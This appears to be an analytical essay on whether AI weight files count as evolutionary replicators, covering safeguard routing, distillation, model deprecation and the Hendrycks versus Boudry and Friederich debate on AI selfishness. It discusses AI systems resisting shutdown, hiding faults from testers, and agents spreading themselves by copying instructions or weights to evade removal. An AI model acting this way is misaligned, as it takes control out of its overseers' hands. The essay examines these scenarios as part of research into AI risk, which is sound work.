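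The weight-centered view accurately describes two products with the same weights but different safeguards and access rules as one replicator with two interactors. But by Haig's rule, whatever two alternatives share is part of the environment. The safeguards and access rules, rather than the shared weights, can therefore explain why one product has more users than the other, and a description of deployments has to include them anyway.

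With an earlier pair, a single deployment ran on two weight files. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), certain risky requests to Fable 5 went to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 where its safety classifiers didn't trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they did. When Fable 5 came back in July after an export ban, many users thought it had become less intelligent, according to the blogger paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026). An outside tester soon found that the weights were the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anyone who gave up on Fable 5 because of those answers was rejecting output from Opus 4.8's weights.

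The next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, had a similar problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls them two configurations of one model and acknowledges that Fable's classifiers will block some harmless requests. According to paddo, these blocks lowered Fable 5.1's score on a programming benchmark by about five points, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Still, it helped to know that Fable 5's weights hadn't changed. Someone who had only measured its behavior might have concluded that Anthropic had retrained it and that the lost performance couldn't be recovered. Knowing about the weights made it possible to predict that relaxing the classifier would bring the performance back. So a fact about weights can pass the tests of prediction and intervention, but stating that the weights were the same requires no theory of replicators.

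### Counting copies

A weight-level account needs a measure of a file's success. The obvious measure, the number of copies, is imperfect because engineers decide how many copies to run, largely based on cost, and one running copy can answer many users at once.

Suppose model X gets 10 million requests an hour and each running copy can handle 50,000, so its owner runs 200 copies. Model Y gets 2 million requests, but it is larger and each copy handles only 10,000, so its owner also runs 200. Better software then doubles what each copy of X can handle.

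| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| X's share of requests | 83% | 83% |
| Running copies of X | 200 | 100 |
| Running copies of Y | 200 | 200 |
| X's share of copies | 50% | 33% |

X is as popular as before, but a count of files would show it declining. Something similar may happen with real upgrades. Anthropic states that Fable 5.2 produces output up to 30 percent faster than Fable 5.1. If each copy did 30 percent more work as a result, the same demand would need about 23 percent fewer copies. Selling a model through more companies can increase the number of copies even if no new users arrive. TechSpot notes that Fable 5.1 is available through cloud platforms as well as Anthropic's own services, and each platform may need copies in its own data centers.

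Biologists avoid a similar problem by counting organisms, or the genes that reach the next generation. An elephant has far more copies of its genes than a mouse does because it has more cells, but biologists don't conclude that elephant genes are fitter. A defender of the weight-centered view could likewise count only archived files, from which engineers make new copies. But a company may keep three archived copies of its most popular model and three of a failed one. To say that the popular model is more successful, the defender has to count users, requests or descendants, as the population-level account already does.

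The number of copies is more informative for models that anyone can download, because someone chose to make each download. But one download may serve a whole hospital, and another may never run.

### A model that OpenAI held back

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anyone tracking only released deployments would miss this decision. If a population-level account also counts candidate checkpoints, the decision can be described as selection against one of them. At the level of weights, the same event is that people stopped copying a file for use.

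The model's faults may reappear if OpenAI trains a later model from the same weights. Deleting the weights file would prevent that, but the faults may still come back if OpenAI reuses the training recipe, since the recipe may have caused them.

OpenAI's listed precautions for its Astra models include monitoring of the model's actions and reasoning, an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, and encrypted checkpoints, which are useless to a thief without the key. OpenAI also held back some large training runs for future versions of Astra until it had stricter requirements for the training environment, and restarted one of them on August 28. Delaying a training run prevents new variants from arising, which is a sensible precaution whether or not the weights are replicators. The case for encryption is equally simple, because a stolen unencrypted file works as well as the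 original.

### Descent without a copied file

The Next Web reported that in September 2026 US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. If the agencies are right, those companies' models inherited abilities from American ones without anyone copying a weight file. A family tree of weight files would show no link between the Chinese and American models. The population-level account does better here because it lets us count the distilled models as descendants and predict that they will resemble their teachers.

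The difference also affects how companies protect their models. Encrypting checkpoints doesn't prevent distillation, because a distiller needs only the model's answers. Fable 5's safeguards work on the answers instead. According to Axios, Fable 5 passed certain distillation requests to Opus 4.8, so a student model trained on those answers would have learned from the weaker model.

A thief who copied Fable's weight file, by contrast, would get everything in it, including abilities that the model rarely shows. It is useful to know that theft transfers more than distillation, but this follows from the difference between a complete copy and a sample of answers. A defender could call the abilities themselves replicators, since theft and distillation both transfer them. That would defend the idea that replicators are involved, but not the claim that they are weight files.

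### Bringing back a retired model

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. A retired model could therefore return after years without users. Models have already come back after shorter absences. For example, Anthropic made Mythos 5 unavailable, then restored access for a set of US organizations once the government approved.

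Counting only active deployments would mean treating Mythos 5 as extinct and then as newly arisen. Ecologists face the same difficulty with plants that disappear from a field and grow back from seeds in the soil, and they solve it by counting the buried seeds as part of the population. Researchers can count stored checkpoints in the same way.

Unlike a seed, which produces a new plant, a weight file brings back exactly the same model. Over a few months, storage alone can explain this, because a file can sit untouched on one drive. Over decades, copying becomes important. If a drive has a 2 percent chance of failing each year, a file stored only on that drive has a 36 percent chance of lasting fifty years. Engineers can remove most of that risk by moving the file to new drives and checking each copy against the last.

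Exact copying therefore explains how a company can restore a lineage unchanged, which a description based only on resemblance would not. But this explanation needs only the idea of high-fidelity copying. As the return of Fable 5 showed, the same weights don't guarantee the same behavior. To bring back the old deployment, a company would also need the original system prompt, safeguards and serving software.

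### Traits that share a file

Traits in the same weight file can spread together even if users want only one of them. Anthropic reported some regressions in how Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm. A company that chose either model for its coding ability would also get those regressions. Geneticists call the corresponding process hitchhiking, in which a gene variant becomes more common because it is close to a favored variant on the same chromosome.

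Suppose model A codes better than model B but handles 8 percent of conversations about self-harm badly, compared with 5 percent for B. If A's share of use rises from 40 to 70 percent because of its coding, the overall rate of bad handling rises from 6.2 to 7.1 percent. The Price equation gives the size of this rise but assumes that better coding and worse handling occur together. Copying whole files explains why they stay together, so it passes the test of explanation.

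Genetics also has a formula for how fast such associations break up. Let D be the strength of the association between two gene variants, and r the chance that recombination separates them in one generation. After t generations of random mating:

D after t generations = D at the start × (1 − r)ᵗ

For genes on different chromosomes, r is one half, so the association halves each generation. When people copy whole weight files, r is zero and the association doesn't weaken. Suppose a fifth of new models get their coding ability and their handling of self-harm from different parents, chosen independently, perhaps because developers use a separate teacher for each. Then r is 0.2, and about a third of the association remains after five generations.

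This is the best case for borrowing ideas from genetics, but the size of the copied piece explains the result. Genes are replicators in sexual species too, and there the traits they affect often separate quickly. So we can tell which traits will stay together from knowing that people copy the whole file, but not from knowing that something is a replicator.

Traits can also spread together for reasons other than a shared file. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, accuracy fell along with token use because models get more answers right when they write out their working. That link would probably remain after distillation.

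### Why a public release is hard to reverse

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, became public on November 4, 2026. Anyone can now copy them. When OpenAI delayed an earlier open model, its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave as a reason for caution that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*).

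Suppose a developer asks everyone who downloaded a model to delete it, and each person independently has a 99.9 percent chance of doing so. The chance that every copy disappears is about 90 percent with 100 copies, but about 1 in 22,000 with 10,000 copies. Accurate copying makes this worse for the developer, because one surviving file can replace all the others without loss of quality.

The practical advice is to decide before release, but the same advice applies to a confidential document. Either kind of release is hard to reverse because many independent people have exact copies. To say that downloaded weights are also evolving, we would need evidence about variants, such as evidence that people copy fine-tunes without safeguards more often than fine-tunes with them. Accounts of evolution with and without replicators could both use that evidence.

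### From replicators to selfish AI

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), the best-known argument that evolution will make AI selfish, starts from Lewontin's conditions rather than from replicators. It renames heredity "retention" and supports the conditions with the Price equation. Calling weights replicators may seem to imply that AI will be selfish, because Dawkins described genes, which are replicators, as selfish.

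Retention requires only some similarity between successive versions. Hendrycks states that it doesn't require copying or reproduction, citing Godfrey-Smith's *The Replicator in Retrospect*. AIs can meet the condition if they imitate earlier AIs, or if developers train them from scratch using the same architectures and data. This part of the argument therefore doesn't depend on anyone copying weight files.

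Hendrycks comes closer to Dawkins in defining selfishness. Behavior is selfish if it helps spread an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. Hendrycks calls this an "information-centered view" in an appendix. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual but selfish as a carrier of information, because the relatives it protects share that information. By this definition, an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, even if it has no concept of a person.

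Hendrycks also argues that AIs will tend to favor one another over humans because they have more information in common with each other. But shared information isn't enough for selection to favor helping. If half the agents in a market run weight file A and half run file B, agents that help only users of their own file can make that file more common. If every agent runs A, helping another copy gives A no advantage, because there is no rival file to displace.

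A more concrete part of the argument doesn't depend on AIs helping their copies. Hendrycks imagines two AIs, one easy to switch off and one so closely tied to daily operations that switching it off is inconvenient. The second is more likely to stay in use. This is selection through survival, as when quartz outlasts other minerals in weathering granite, and it would happen even if neither AI had copies or descendants.

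### The comparison with domestication

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of a "semantic shift". Hendrycks shows that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions, then predicts selfishness because natural selection usually produces it. But Boudry and Friederich think the prediction holds only for blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses what survives.

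Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions and has produced many obedient and gentle animals, partly because people killed aggressive dogs or refused to breed from them. But breeders who wanted fighting dogs produced those too. Boudry and Friederich therefore don't claim that domesticated AI must be safe. An army could breed AI for lethality while keeping full control over which systems it copied.

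Hendrycks partly anticipates this objection in the appendix, arguing that people who select AIs are themselves under pressure to compete, so they often choose what keeps them competitive rather than what they would ideally want. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can reward safety. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safe flights, and flying has become much safer. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aviation because it has far more uses and its developers understand it less well.

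In the Price equation, the two sides disagree about whether the selection term for selfish traits is positive or negative. Suppose a tendency to resist being switched off deters 10 percent of customers, but the rest keep the model 20 percent longer. The model's total use is then 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times that of a rival without the tendency, so the trait spreads. If the tendency deters 25 percent, the figure is 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.90, and the trait declines. Both results are the same whether or not the weights are replicators.

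The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra counts in favor of Boudry and Friederich, because OpenAI selected against a model that failed its alignment tests. A more serious worry is that developers can't select against faults their tests don't detect. Boudry and Friederich reply that a model must already be selfish before it will hide its motives from testers, so the argument risks being circular. That reply seems too quick, because in the simulation of selection on beliefs described earlier, harmful beliefs that looked good on tests became more common even though no model was hiding anything.

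Boudry and Friederich think that talk of selfish replicators helps mainly when no other intelligent agent is doing the selecting. For example, breeders' preference for cute puppies is enough to explain why cocker spaniels are cute, without saying that the spaniels' genes manipulate breeders. Their view fits Godfrey-Smith's criticism of treating genes as agents. But breeders who select for looks can also spread inherited diseases without meaning to, and explaining that requires knowing which genes are inherited together. So gene-level facts can be useful even under deliberate selection, without any talk of selfishness.

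Müller and colleagues distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. In a passage Boudry quotes, they say that open-weight models, which many people copy and modify, look "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that many breeders with different tastes are still breeders. Medieval farmers produced crop varieties through countless separate decisions, without any central program.

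Both sides agree that if AI systems began copying themselves without supervision, incomplete attempts to remove them could favor the systems best at evading removal, much as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. By Boudry and Friederich's own standard, the replicator description should be most useful in this case.

An AI agent could spread without copying its weights. It might copy only its instructions to new accounts and send all its requests to a company's servers, where the weights stay. The company could stop it by closing the accounts, while a search for stolen weights would find nothing. If the agent copied its own weights onto other computers, closing accounts wouldn't be enough. To know which response will work, we have to find out what the agent copies, and describing it as a replicator doesn't specify that.

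### Measurements that could separate the accounts

A direct test would compare lineages that begin with the same parents but descend in different ways. Researchers could take twenty checkpoints that differ in several traits and make four kinds of offspring from each:

- an exact copy;
- a fine-tuned copy;
- a student distilled into new random weights;
- a model retrained from scratch with the parent's recipe.

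They could then give all the offspring randomly assigned system prompts, and compare each with its parent and with unrelated models of the same size and training budget. If only the copied and fine-tuned models resemble their parents more than the unrelated models do, then traits are inherited mostly through copied weights. If the retrained models resemble their parents just as closely, the training recipe may matter more.

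Several generations would be a better test than one. Suppose a trait z has one part, g, that depends on the weights and another, e, that depends on randomly assigned prompts, so that z = g + e. If the variance of g is 4 and the variance of e is 1, the slope of offspring on parent is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. When people copy the weights exactly, g stays the same, so the slope of grandchild on grandparent is also 0.8.

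In distillation, the student learns from the teacher's outputs, which include the effects of the teacher's prompt. If each student shows 80 percent of the difference its teacher showed, the slope is again 0.8 in the first generation, but it shrinks with every further generation.

| Generations apart | Slope with exact copying | Slope with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
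| 5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

A population-level account based only on the resemblance between parent and offspring would predict the same future for both lineages. Adding that an underlying cause is passed on intact corrects the prediction. This is probably the most that the replicator idea can contribute here, although adding that the weights are copied exactly would correct the prediction just as well.

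Real lineages may fit neither column. In Vo and colleagues' experiment, the tenth generation mentioned owls in 21.1 percent of answers. If the preference for owls had kept fading as fast as it did in the first step, that figure would have been about 0.3 percent.

A constant slope wouldn't prove that it is the weights that pass on intact, because an unchanged recipe could produce the same pattern. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could train weights from one lineage with the recipe of another and see whether the resulting models more closely resemble the lineage that supplied the weights or the one that supplied the recipe, much as Itzhak and colleagues did with base models and fine-tuning data.

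Researchers could also select for coding ability while tracking how models handle conversations about self-harm, both in copied lineages and in students distilled only from coding answers. If how models handle these conversations changes only in the copied lineages, the two traits were probably inherited together because they were in the same file. If it changes in both groups, the two traits may be causally linked, or the coding answers may carry traces of both traits.

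A model can inherit a trait that has no effect on its popularity, so that effect needs a separate test. A company could run two weight files with the same prompts, prices and safeguards, then run one weight file with two different sets of prompts, prices and safeguards, and compare how many users stay in each case. The family trees on Hugging Face aren't enough for this test, because they don't record the prompts people use with a model or how long they keep using it.
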